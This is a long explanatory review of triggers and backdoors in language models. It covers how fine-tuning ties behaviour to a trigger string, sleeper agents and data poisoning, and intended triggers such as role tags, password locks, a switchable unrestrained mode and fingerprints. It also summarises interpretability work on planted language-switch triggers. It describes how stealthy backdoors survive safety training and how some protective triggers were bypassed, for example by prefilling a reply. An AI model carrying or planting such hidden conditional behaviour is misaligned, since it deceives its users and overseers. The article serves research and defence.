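# Intended triggers and backdoors in language models: how behaviour becomes conditional on a signal

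## What is a trigger, and who trains models to respond to one?

A trigger is a feature of a language model's input that determines whether the model shows a trained behaviour. It may be a string of characters, a special token, a topic or the layout of the prompt. Security researchers have mostly studied triggers as attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a chosen phrase switches on behaviour the model's owner did not intend. Developers also train models to respond to triggers for ordinary purposes, such as telling the developer's instructions apart from a user's, turning off a reasoning mode, or locking a capability behind a password.

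An intended trigger is one that the developer deliberately trains the model to respond to and regards as legitimate. A backdoor is a triggered behaviour that someone planted, or that arose in training, without the knowledge of the people who rely on the model. Both definitions depend on what people know and approve of, so only experiments can show whether a model learns the two in different ways.

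### How fine-tuning ties behaviour to input

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, each of them an input *x* paired with a wanted output *y*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the aim as

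$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where Φ stands for the model's weights and *t* counts through the tokens of the output. In words: change the weights so that each token of the wanted output becomes more probable, given the input and the part of the output that comes before it. If the model gave "Lima" a probability of 0.2 after some question, training on that question might raise it to 0.6, and the other tokens would lose what "Lima" gained.

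These probabilities are conditional on the whole input. Suppose every example containing a certain phrase has one kind of answer and every other example has another kind. A model that ignores the phrase can at best divide its probability between the two kinds. A model whose output depends on the phrase can predict both well, so training favours that dependence. Nothing in the expression marks any part of *x* as the trigger, so the model could just as well learn to depend on some other feature that always accompanies the phrase.

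Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Where a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix *W*, the adapted layer multiplies it by *W* + *BA*, and training changes only the two thin matrices *B* and *A*. These small matrices make up the LoRA adapter. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In many experiments on triggers, researchers train only an adapter.

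### System prompts and role tags

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. Role tags are special tokens that mark which parts come from the system, the user, a tool or the model. These tags are conventions, and they can differ even between models with the same origin. Two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different tags, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. For its Gemma models, Google adds the tags to every instruction-tuning example and reserves tokens for them in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* adds that anyone fine-tuning the pretrained model may choose another scheme, as long as they use the same one in training and when running the model.

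A system prompt is text, usually at the start of a conversation, that directs how the model should act. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one that opens every conversation in the Claude apps. That prompt supplies current information, for instance about Anthropic's products, and encourages behaviours such as discussing topics factually. Companies that build on OpenAI's models write comparable instructions in "developer" messages, which the models prioritise over the user's messages. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* compares the developer message to a function in a programming language and the user's message to its arguments. The model therefore gives the same sentence more weight inside developer tags than inside user tags. This makes the tag a trigger in the sense defined above, though it triggers a way of treating the text that follows rather than a particular reply.

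### The conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of how to detect backdoors, write the behaviour of a triggered model as a conditional policy with two cases:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *T* is the trigger, *p*<sup>b</sup> the baseline distribution over outputs, and *p*<sup>t</sup> the target distribution that replaces it when the trigger is in the input. They call a model that follows such a policy a sleeper agent, a term from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 work. The target behaviour is typically malicious, and the cases they study all come from poisoned training data, which contains examples that teach the hidden behaviour.

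The target is a distribution over replies, so it can still depend on the rest of the input. In one test task, the model answers every triggered prompt with the same hostile sentence, whatever the user requests. In another, it writes insecure code, but the request still determines what the code is for.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, use almost the same formula for triggers that developers want. They replace the test "*T* is in *x*" with an activation function *A*(*T*, *x*), which equals 1 when it detects the trigger. The function can be anything from exact string matching to a learned classifier. This notation is more accurate because a fine-tuned model detects the trigger through its weights, not through a line of code that looks for the string. The weights compute a test that agreed with the intended condition on the training examples but may cover more than *T*, or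 less. The two-case formula is therefore best read as the trainer's specification, and how closely a given model meets it has to be measured.

### A worked example

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small, harmless example in which a model is trained to name capital cities. Many of the questions include the user's guess (a user asks for Peru's capital and adds that it is probably Quito), and the target reply names the right city anyway. In 12.5% of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target reply agrees with the guess. After training, the model answers Lima when the question about Peru appears without the phrase and Quito when it appears with it.

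Four measures describe how such a model behaves.

| Measure | Test inputs | What the tester counts | In the capital-city model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rate (attack papers: attack success rate) | Contain the trigger | Replies that show the trained behaviour | The user's wrong city after "Quartz ledger:"; near 100% |
| Accuracy without the trigger | Lack the trigger | Correct replies | The right capital after a plain question; about 88% |
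| Leakage | Lack the trigger | Replies that show the trained behaviour | The user's wrong city after a plain question |
| Near-trigger activation | Resemble the trigger | Replies that show the trained behaviour | The user's wrong city after a similar phrase |

An error counts as leakage only if the reply repeats the user's suggestion. A small model may also get a capital wrong because it doesn't know it, so the 88% doesn't imply that leakage is 12%. A stealthy backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged, so the relevant comparison is with a clean model.

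For the last row, the tester needs near-trigger inputs, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour. Khilar built some into the training data. These decoy prefixes share part of the trigger's wording and appear as often as it does, but the replies after them are correct. Khilar included them so that a detection method could not succeed merely by detecting that some prefix was special. They also make the training data favour the exact trigger. Without them, the rule "agree with the user if an odd phrase comes first" would fit the examples as well as "agree with the user after Quartz ledger".

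Papers do not all use these names for the same quantities. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Their "clean accuracy" is the share of untriggered outputs that stay in the original language, so leakage in that experiment is 100% minus clean accuracy. They also report a near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar-looking but distinct trigger on which the model does not switch. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report a "trigger rate" that pools the original training prompt with two paraphrases and two one-word edits of it, which combines activation and near-trigger behaviour in one number. A trigger rate of 30% could therefore mean that the exact prompt works nearly always and its variants hardly ever,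 or that all five work some of the time.

### Who puts triggers there

Attackers plant backdoors by secretly adding examples to the training data. One of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger string and continue text normally otherwise. The attacker in their threat model wants the trigger to work reliably and the model to show no visible change without it, so ordinary evaluations, whose prompts lack the trigger, can miss the backdoor. Safety researchers became particularly worried about such models, known as sleeper agents, after Hubinger and colleagues found that the hidden behaviour could survive later safety training.

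A model can learn a trigger by accident, with no attacker involved. Developers assemble the later stages of training from many separate datasets, each with its own phrasing and format, and a model's behaviour can come to depend on these differences. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced unintended behaviours to this cause and looked for them in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and other frontier models. In one example, a model rejects true facts when they come in a particular question format. A topic can also become a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The models then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to cooking, but only when the question mentioned fishing or the sea.

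Control codes are the oldest common form of intended trigger. Li and colleagues trace them to CTRL, a 2019 language model in which explicit codes governed the style and content of the text. System prompts are the most flexible form, since a developer can write a new one in plain language without retraining the model. A password-locked model hides a capability until the password appears in the prompt. Reserved tokens, such as Gemma's role tags, have their own entries in the vocabulary, and a developer can ensure that no text a user types produces them. Africa and Holmes added a token of this kind for a variant of inoculation prompting, which requests an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the behaviour stays tied to the request. They removed the token before deployment. Model owners also train watermarks, in which the model answers a secret phrase with a signature that identifies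 where the model came from.

The two groups differ in whether the people responsible for the model know about the trigger and want it. Secrecy is a less reliable distinction. Li and colleagues describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent and malicious ones as designed for stealth, but their survey also covers passwords and watermarks, which work only while outsiders do not know them. An accidental cue is hidden from everybody, including the developer whose data produced it.

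### Too broad and too narrow

A learned condition can be too broad, so that the behaviour appears where it should not, or too narrow, so that the behaviour fails to appear where it should. For example, a voice assistant might wake up because a television character has a name similar to its own, or stay silent when its owner has a cold.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a clear case of models responding too broadly. They trained several models to respond to the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens, and then tested fragments of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one randomly chosen token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also responded often, especially to fragments of three or more tokens, while those built on Phi-4-mini-instruct were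 less susceptible. Measuring the activation rate only on the full trigger would have missed these responses to fragments.

Alibaba's widely used Qwen3 models provide an example of the too-narrow kind. They can reason at length before answering or answer at once, and a user can choose the latter by adding the flag "/no_think" to a message. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained this behaviour by fine-tuning the models on examples of both modes. In examples with the flag, the target output has an empty reasoning block followed by the answer. The switch also exists as a software setting. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes this setting as inserting the empty block at the start of the model's turn, so that the model goes straight to its response.

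Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested such controls on six models, including Qwen3, and found that visible reasoning often continued in the ordinary answer. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out inferential steps in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. This may be partly because teaching a model to leave the reasoning block empty does not necessarily teach it to leave the working out of its answer. Strictly instructing the models to give only the answer reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On open-ended tasks, across the five models whose thinking mode could be turned off completely, this instruction raised the share of bare answers from near zero to roughly 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The switch's effectiveness also depended on the kind of question, with visible reasoning rarest on yes-or-no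 questions, more common on multiple-choice questions and most common on open-ended ones.

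## Does training treat an intended trigger differently from a backdoor?

Training treats an intended trigger and a backdoor the same way. A developer and an attacker who fine-tune the same model in the same way on the same examples end up with the same weights, whatever their intentions. In practice they rarely choose the same examples, so intended triggers and backdoors can still differ.

### The argument from the loss function

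The usual loss, *L*, is the sum of log-probabilities from the previous section with its sign reversed. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights θ to reduce it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

where η is the size of the step and the gradient, ∇*L*, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The update depends on the current weights, the inputs and the outputs. No variable stands for who wrote the examples or whether the model's owner approves of them.

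Suppose two people train the capital-city model from the previous section on the same file, one to test a backdoor detector and the other to mislead users. The gradients don't depend on whether the behaviour is called a backdoor or a feature, so if both people use the same starting weights, settings, random seed and order of examples, every update and the finished model will be identical. Identical weights mean identical internal circuits, so a study of circuits could distinguish an intended trigger from a backdoor only where their training differed.

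The published formulas fit this argument. *CROW* (2024), which presents a defence against backdoors, sets the ordinary loss of a language model beside the loss of a poisoned one. Both add up negative log-probabilities, and only the dataset differs. Some trainers weight the ordinary and the triggered examples separately:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{ordinary}}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{triggered}}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

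Here ℓ is the loss on one example, 𝔼 is an average over the examples, and λ is the weight of the triggered examples. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks, uses an objective of this form with the attacker's replies in the second term. *Backdoor4Good* (Li and colleagues), which has the same first author, uses it with replies that a developer wants.

Preference training, in which each input comes with a preferred and a rejected reply, is no different in this respect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, used it to build a form of access control. One of their models answers medical questions only when the prompt contains a secret key of ten random tokens, which they designed "as a backdoor trigger". For a restricted question *x* with the key *k* in front of it, the loss is

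$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid k,x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid k,x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid k,x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid k,x)}\right)$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred reply, *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one, *P*<sub>ref</sub> the model before this training, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that controls how far the model may drift from *P*<sub>ref</sub>. With the key, the detailed answer is the preferred reply and a refusal is the rejected one. Without the key, the two change places. "Preferred" is only a label on a reply, and an attacker can attach it to any reply at all.

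The same weights can contain an intended trigger for one person and a backdoor for another. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the ordinary loss to train Qwen3-8B to reply in three ways: safely and helpfully, with no safety restraint, or with a refusal. A different random string in the system prompt selects each mode. They want the unrestrained mode for internal testing and insist that their strings are not covert triggers. That is true for their own team, but if they passed the weights to a customer without mentioning the string for the unrestrained mode, the customer would have a backdoored model.

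In the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark, Li and colleagues class triggered refusal as an attack because it denies service to anyone whose prompt contains the trigger. The *Backdoor4Good* benchmark uses it as a safety feature that makes the model refuse harmful requests when the trigger is present. Both teams fine-tuned adapters on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The activation rate was between 82% and 93% for the five attack methods and 100% for the safety feature. This difference is not evidence that models learn wanted triggers more readily, because the experiments also differed in their triggers, requests and training data.

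In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature by inspecting the data. Working with image classifiers, they define a feature as any function that returns 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, such as "contains cat ears", and every backdoor trigger fits this definition. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, after which a hat on a picture of something else pushed the classifier towards "cat". Tennis balls had a similar effect in the standard ImageNet data, without any tampering. The researchers' detector relies on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature, the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output most. That may be a good way to find attacks, but it would flag a thoroughly trained intended trigger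 just as readily.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument is based on the starting weights and examples being the same in the two cases, but a trainer's purpose can influence both. A developer might name a trigger "safety mode", and a pretrained model already has associations with those words. Attackers want harmful replies more often than developers do, and a model with safety training initially gives such replies a low probability.

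In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) show that much the same fine-tuning can produce different behaviour depending on the starting model. They fine-tuned two small Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo on data in which some harmful requests ended in an arbitrary word and were answered only with "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers. With enough of these examples, all three models began nearly every triggered reply with "Sure". The Llama models then went on to produce harmful content in 60–80% of cases, while GPT-3.5 stopped after the one word. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's stronger safety training, but they did not test that explanation, and the models differ in other ways.

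Some attackers control more than the training examples, so finding no trigger in the training data does not rule out a backdoor. *BackdoorLLM* includes attacks that edit the weights directly or steer the model's internal activations. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a theoretical method by which a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Anyone with a secret key can then alter any input slightly to make the model misclassify it. Even proof that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm would not rule out such a backdoor, since the trainer can manipulate the algorithm's random numbers.

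### What usually differs in practice

Developers have adapted backdoor methods for several protective uses besides access control and switchable modes. When a company lets customers fine-tune its model, a customer can undo the model's safety training. To counter this, *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method also called SafeTrigger. The company adds a few examples of safe answers to the customer's data, each with a secret prompt in front, and later puts the same prompt in front of every request. Instructional Fingerprinting, by Xu and colleagues, is a watermark that makes the model produce an odd phrase when given a secret string, even after someone else has fine-tuned it.

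Li and Kim (2026) rebuilt SudoLM, SafeTrigger and Instructional Fingerprinting in *Position: Retire the "Positive Backdoor" Label*. The table shows the designs they used, alongside the two other methods.

| Method | Trigger | Triggered examples | Near-trigger examples in training | Who knows the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Backdoor4Good* | A token that names the mode | 200 per task | None | The model's owner |
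| Switchable modes (Si and colleagues) | A random string for each mode | About 11,000 per mode in English | The strings for the other modes | Whoever runs the server |
| SudoLM | Ten random tokens | More than 1,000 | None | Authorised users |
| SafeTrigger | A random secret prompt | 11 | None | The company that hosts the model |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Secret strings in a fixed template | 8 | 8 | The model's owner |

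An attacker has reason to use few examples, since any of them could expose the attack. A developer can use thousands, though the table shows that some use fewer than a dozen. The examples also differ in variety. Si and colleagues pair each prompt with all three strings, each with a different answer, so that only the string predicts which answer is right. SafeTrigger's eleven examples each cover a different kind of harm.

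The meaning of a trigger may affect how well it works. In *BackdoorLLM*, an attack whose triggers include the year "2024" changed the sentiment of 5–13% of triggered replies, while an attack with a single-word trigger changed 65–92%. Li and colleagues suggest that a number has too little distinctive meaning to work well as a trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack that uses "2024" produced refusals 93% of the time in Llama-2-13B-Chat.

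Few of these methods train on near-trigger inputs, and a wrong string can still change the model's behaviour. Si and colleagues gave each reply 100 points if it was safe and helpful, 50 if it was a refusal and 0 if it was unsafe. On English prompts, a model trained on both English and Chinese safety rules averaged 97.5 with the right strings, 94.0 with no system prompt and 90.8 with a random string. We can't tell from the average whether the random string led to more refusals or more unsafe answers.

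None of the five methods makes its trigger public, whereas Qwen3's "/no_think" flag and the role tags of open models are public. Secrecy has no effect on the gradients, but it determines who can test a trigger and how much damage a leak would do.

### The results of Backdoor4Good

*Backdoor4Good* (B4G) is a general framework for using backdoor training as a developer's tool. It adds a utility function *U* to the trigger *T* and activation function *A* of the previous section. *U* gives the reply the developer wants once the trigger is active.

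Li and colleagues tested four tasks. In the safety task, the trigger makes the model refuse harmful requests. In the style task, it adds a fixed friendly opening. In the access task, it unlocks medical answers, which begin with a notice that access is granted. In the identity task, it produces a fixed signature. They trained each behaviour separately into Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. Each run took roughly two to four minutes.

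The activation rate was 100% in 14 of the 16 combinations. Both exceptions involved Gemma, which reached 94% for style and 82% for access. Leakage never exceeded 4%. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough, and 5-token triggers generally worked about as well as 30-token triggers.

These are good results for fairly easy behaviours, since the triggered reply contains a fixed phrase in three of the four tasks. The tests compare only inputs with and without the trigger, so a similar token might also trigger the behaviour. Li and colleagues conclude that the models kept their general abilities, but not all their evidence supports this. Every model scored exactly 50% on RTE, a test with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. On a sentiment test, Qwen's accuracy ranged from 72% to 86% depending on which behaviour it had learned.

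Intended triggers can also interfere with each other. When Li and colleagues trained all four triggers into the same model, the triggers still activated almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 and Qwen, but Gemma's access trigger failed much more often than before. Further training on general instructions mostly left the triggers working, while training on code weakened some of them.

### The case against "positive backdoors"

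Li and Kim agree that useful and malicious triggers share a mechanism, but they draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They want researchers to stop saying "positive backdoor" because readers may think it means that good intentions make the method safe. They propose the term "Secret Alignment" for any hidden link between a trigger and a behaviour, and would presume every protective use insecure until rigorous tests show otherwise. They respond to the objection that owners should use cryptography instead by arguing that people will adopt triggers anyway, because triggers require few resources, so the claims of protection need testing.

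The new name also has problems, because "alignment" is not a neutral word and "secret" excludes public switches such as Qwen3's. But the demand for testing does not depend on the name, and Li and Kim support it with experiments on Llama-2-7B models. The table gives their verdict on each of six criteria and a relevant result for each.

| Criterion | Instructional Fingerprinting | SafeTrigger | SudoLM |
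|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: the trigger works | Pass: 100% activation | Pass: harmful answers fell from about 95% to 5% | Fail: 93% accuracy on medical questions, 67% on questions about invented authors |
| Harmlessness: normal use does not suffer | Pass: benchmark scores barely changed | Fail: a maths score fell from 24% to 18% | Fail: a general-knowledge score fell from 42% to 36% |
| Persistence: the trigger survives later training | Pass: still 100% after further training on three datasets | Pass: harmful answers stayed at or below 8%, with the safety examples added again | Fail: medical accuracy fell from 93% to 72% on one dataset |
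| Efficiency: little data and computing | Pass: 128 examples in all | Mixed: few examples, but they must cover many kinds of harm | Fail: large sets of restricted and public questions |
| Robustness: the link withstands variation and attack | Fail: similar prompts set it off | Fail: a competing trigger weakened it | Fail: 46% of restricted medical questions answered without the key under attack |
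| Reliability: no new risks in deployment | Fail: a rival can add a second fingerprint and claim ownership | Fail: no protection against a common jailbreak | Fail: 42.5% correct on restricted facts, against 87.5% after ordinary fine-tuning |

The measurements are more informative than the verdicts, which are rough. In their conference slides, Li and Kim list harmlessness and reliability among SafeTrigger's strengths, but in their paper they mark it as failing on both.

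Instructional Fingerprinting trained a model to produce a fingerprint in response to eight secret strings, but the model also produced it for other prompts, even though the training data included eight decoys, similar strings followed by a neutral reply. When Li and Kim replaced the secret string with ordinary questions, in the same template or a similar one, the model still produced the fingerprint about half the time. With newly generated strings it did so every time, though they tried only eight in each of two templates. The model had apparently learned to respond to a kind of prompt rather than to the eight particular strings. Longer training halved the loss but didn't help with this. The share of fingerprints in 2,000 samples generated without a prompt went from 0.7% to 0.9%, a rise small enough to be chance.

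Liu and colleagues reported that SudoLM reached 99.7% accuracy on the medical task and that none of the wrong keys they tried unlocked an answer. Li and Kim got lower accuracy with a model of the same size, which suggests that the method is hard to reproduce. They also got the model to answer without a key, by supplying the first words of its reply and letting it continue. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding, because a model that rejects wrong keys can still be vulnerable to an attack that doesn't use one.

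The SafeTrigger test comes closest to testing the argument from the loss directly, and in it the company's good purpose gave its trigger no priority over a customer's. Li and Kim acted as a customer who adds 11 examples in which a different trigger precedes harmful answers. The share of harmful requests that got harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 18.9%. With the same 11 examples, changing the learning rate, batch size and length of training moved that share between 13% and 33%.

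Li and Kim explain the overall pattern by whether the trigger produces a single reply or a class of replies, and by how many judgements the model must make first. A fingerprint only requires the model to recall one phrase, whereas SudoLM requires it to judge both whether a question is restricted and whether the key is present. This explanation is plausible, and access control was also the weakest result in B4G. But Li and Kim derived it from three methods, each with a different combination of the two properties, so it still needs testing on other methods.

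### Declared control tokens

Tan and colleagues propose replacing hidden triggers with declared ones. A developer would reserve a short list of tokens, such as TOOL_ON, SAFE_MODE and READ_ONLY, and train the model to enter a restricted mode when one appears. In a tool-only mode, for instance, the model would output only structured tool calls. Software outside the model would enforce this format through grammar-constrained decoding, ruling out at each step every token that would break it. The developer would also log the use of the reserved tokens and test their effects.

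They suggest this design without testing it. Declaring the token would not make the learned condition more exact, because the training would be the same as for a hidden trigger. But it would let auditors measure activation, leakage and near-trigger behaviour, which they can hardly do for a trigger they don't know about. Unlike training, the decoding software could guarantee the right format even if the model failed to respond to the token. It could not guarantee sensible content, so a correctly formatted tool call might still delete the wrong file.

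The choice of token may also matter. When there were few triggered examples, results on untriggered prompts were less stable with the common word "make" as the trigger than with rare triggers such as "xylophone". This is weak evidence for using reserved tokens rather than everyday words.

The "Sure" experiment also shows why testers would have to look for effects beyond a token's declared one. In one version, Tan and colleagues used only harmless prompts as training data, some of which ended in the trigger and had "Sure" as the answer. An auditor reading that data would have seen no sign that the trigger did anything except make the model say "Sure". Yet the smallest Llama model gave unsafe answers to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with about 5% without it.

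## What happens inside the model when a trigger is present?

Training works the same way for intended triggers and backdoors, but this doesn't show how the trained weights produce the triggered behaviour. A trigger might act through the parts of the model that handle ordinary text, or training might build a separate path for it. Much of what researchers learn about backdoors would probably apply to intended triggers too if the parts are shared. If a backdoor has a separate path, an auditor could hope to find it by its unusual activity and remove it without damaging anything else. The most detailed evidence, from models with a harmless language-switching trigger, suggests that the model recognises the trigger through a mechanism specific to it, then produces the behaviour largely with the parts that handle ordinary text.

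The models in these studies are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the list, and a small network called an MLP transforms each token's numbers separately and adds the result. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the last token into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the numbers at any of these stages activations.

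### The Gaperon models

Gaperon is a family of open French-English models with about 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe planting two triggers in these models during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One makes an English text continue in French, and the other makes it continue in German. The developers used 25,600 texts for each trigger, and each text appeared once among trillions of training tokens. On 1,000 new texts, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the 1.5B model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger worked almost as often.

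The developers planted these triggers openly, so they are intended triggers, although the papers all call them backdoors. They are convenient to study because software can identify the language of a reply, and because the model also writes French when the text so far is in French. Researchers can therefore compare how the trigger and ordinary French text lead to the same behaviour.

### Shared attention heads

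Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, made this comparison with activation patching. In this technique, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how the output changes. Lasnier and colleagues calculated the effect of a component *l* as

$$\Delta_l = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a^{(l)}(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a^{(l)}(x)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

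where *x* is the first input, *x̃* the second, *a*<sup>(*l*)</sup> the component's activation and *y* the first token of the French (or German) continuation. A large Δ means that the component carries information that distinguishes the two inputs and matters for the output.

They searched for two sets of attention heads, trigger heads and language heads. For the trigger heads, *x* was an English passage followed by the real trigger, and *x̃* was a similar input with a fake Latin trigger of the same length. For the language heads, neither input had a trigger, and the passage was in French in *x* and in English in *x̃*. In both searches they copied in a head's average activation over many inputs, so the heads that stood out carried something the inputs had in common rather than the details of one passage.

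They then took the ten heads with the largest effects in each search and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. In the 8B model it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, so the two sets shared five and six heads respectively. Across all three model sizes it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 for randomly drawn sets. Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, relied on many of the same heads, so planting the triggers can't have created these heads.

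The most strongly shared head also produced similar output for a trigger and for text in the matching language. Lasnier and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 when the French trigger was compared with French text, or the German trigger with German text, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. It was closer to zero between different languages.

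"Hijack" is a strong word, since only about half of the trigger heads were among the top language heads. The evidence that the models need these shared heads is also mixed. Disabling them made German continuations harder to predict, both with the trigger and after German text, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have backup mechanisms for it.

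### A signal that probes miss

Three months later, largely the same team followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model, numbered 0 to 31. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measured how much of the switch to French each component could restore after they had corrupted the trigger:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}\times 100\%$$

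*LD* is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English tokens. The "clean" run is the one with the trigger intact. The team found three stages.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The trigger usually still worked when its three words were reordered, with four of the five other orders working about 96% of the time and the full reversal 70%. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries cut the share of prompts favouring French from 98% to 12%. The heads apparently assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together.

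From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at that last position. Kulumba and colleagues examined its form with linear probes, simple classifiers that they trained on the model's activations to tell French sentences from English ones. The probes recognised French text at every layer, but for triggered text they assigned French a near-zero probability through most of the middle and late layers, especially layers 17 to 26. Corrupting the last position at any layer still almost completely removed the preference for French, which shows that the signal was present even where the probes did not detect it.

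The last layer's MLP converts the signal into high scores for French tokens. Restoring this MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect, and the probes now also classified the activations as French.

Replacing the trigger with random noise, the usual way to corrupt it, sometimes made the model write gibberish, so the team repeated its main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The late-layer results barely changed, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, which makes the exact depth of the first stage less certain.

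Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural direction for French. Their own check weakens this description, because different pairs of French and English sentences gave different directions in layers 16 to 29. The signal therefore had no stable direction to be orthogonal to. The researchers base their argument on the patching experiments instead.

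The probe result also has a less surprising explanation. The probes learned to recognise text that is already in French, whereas a triggered prompt is English followed by three Latin words, so "English" is a reasonable label for it even if the model is about to write French. The probes might also classify an English request for a French translation as English, but Kulumba and colleagues didn't test one.

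### How both results can hold

The two studies looked at different parts of the network. In the 8B model, most of the trigger heads that Lasnier and colleagues found are in the upper third of the network. The head with the most strongly shared role is in layer 27, just after the layers where the probes most clearly fail to detect the signal. The trigger's signal can therefore have a distinct form in the middle layers and still reach the components near the output that the model ordinarily uses for French. Kulumba and colleagues likewise conclude that the last layer processes the signals from the trigger and from French text in the same way.

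The studies also agree that the process starts in the early layers. Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers and found that information about the trigger forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth. Both teams also noticed attention in layer 17, but its role is unclear because disabling it did not reliably stop the switch.

This arrangement makes sense because the model has to learn to write French anyway to predict the French text in its training data. Predicting the poisoned texts as well only requires a detector for three Latin words and a connection from that detector to the model's existing ability to write French. A second French generator would not reduce the loss any further.

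### Detecting a trigger and acting on it

A model can contain a detector that identifies a trigger perfectly but plays almost no part in producing the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) showed this in the Gaperon models by using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of those features respond to something a person can recognise.

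They scored each feature as a detector by its F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on no other. They then removed the best-scoring features while the trigger was present, to see whether the switch stopped, and added single features to English prompts without a trigger, to see whether the switch happened anyway. The table shows the best result of each kind among autoencoders of one design, trained on text with extra triggered examples, at layer 15 of the 8B model. Results in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

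| Trigger | Source of the features | Best F1 | Replies in the target language after adding a feature | Fall in target-language replies after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
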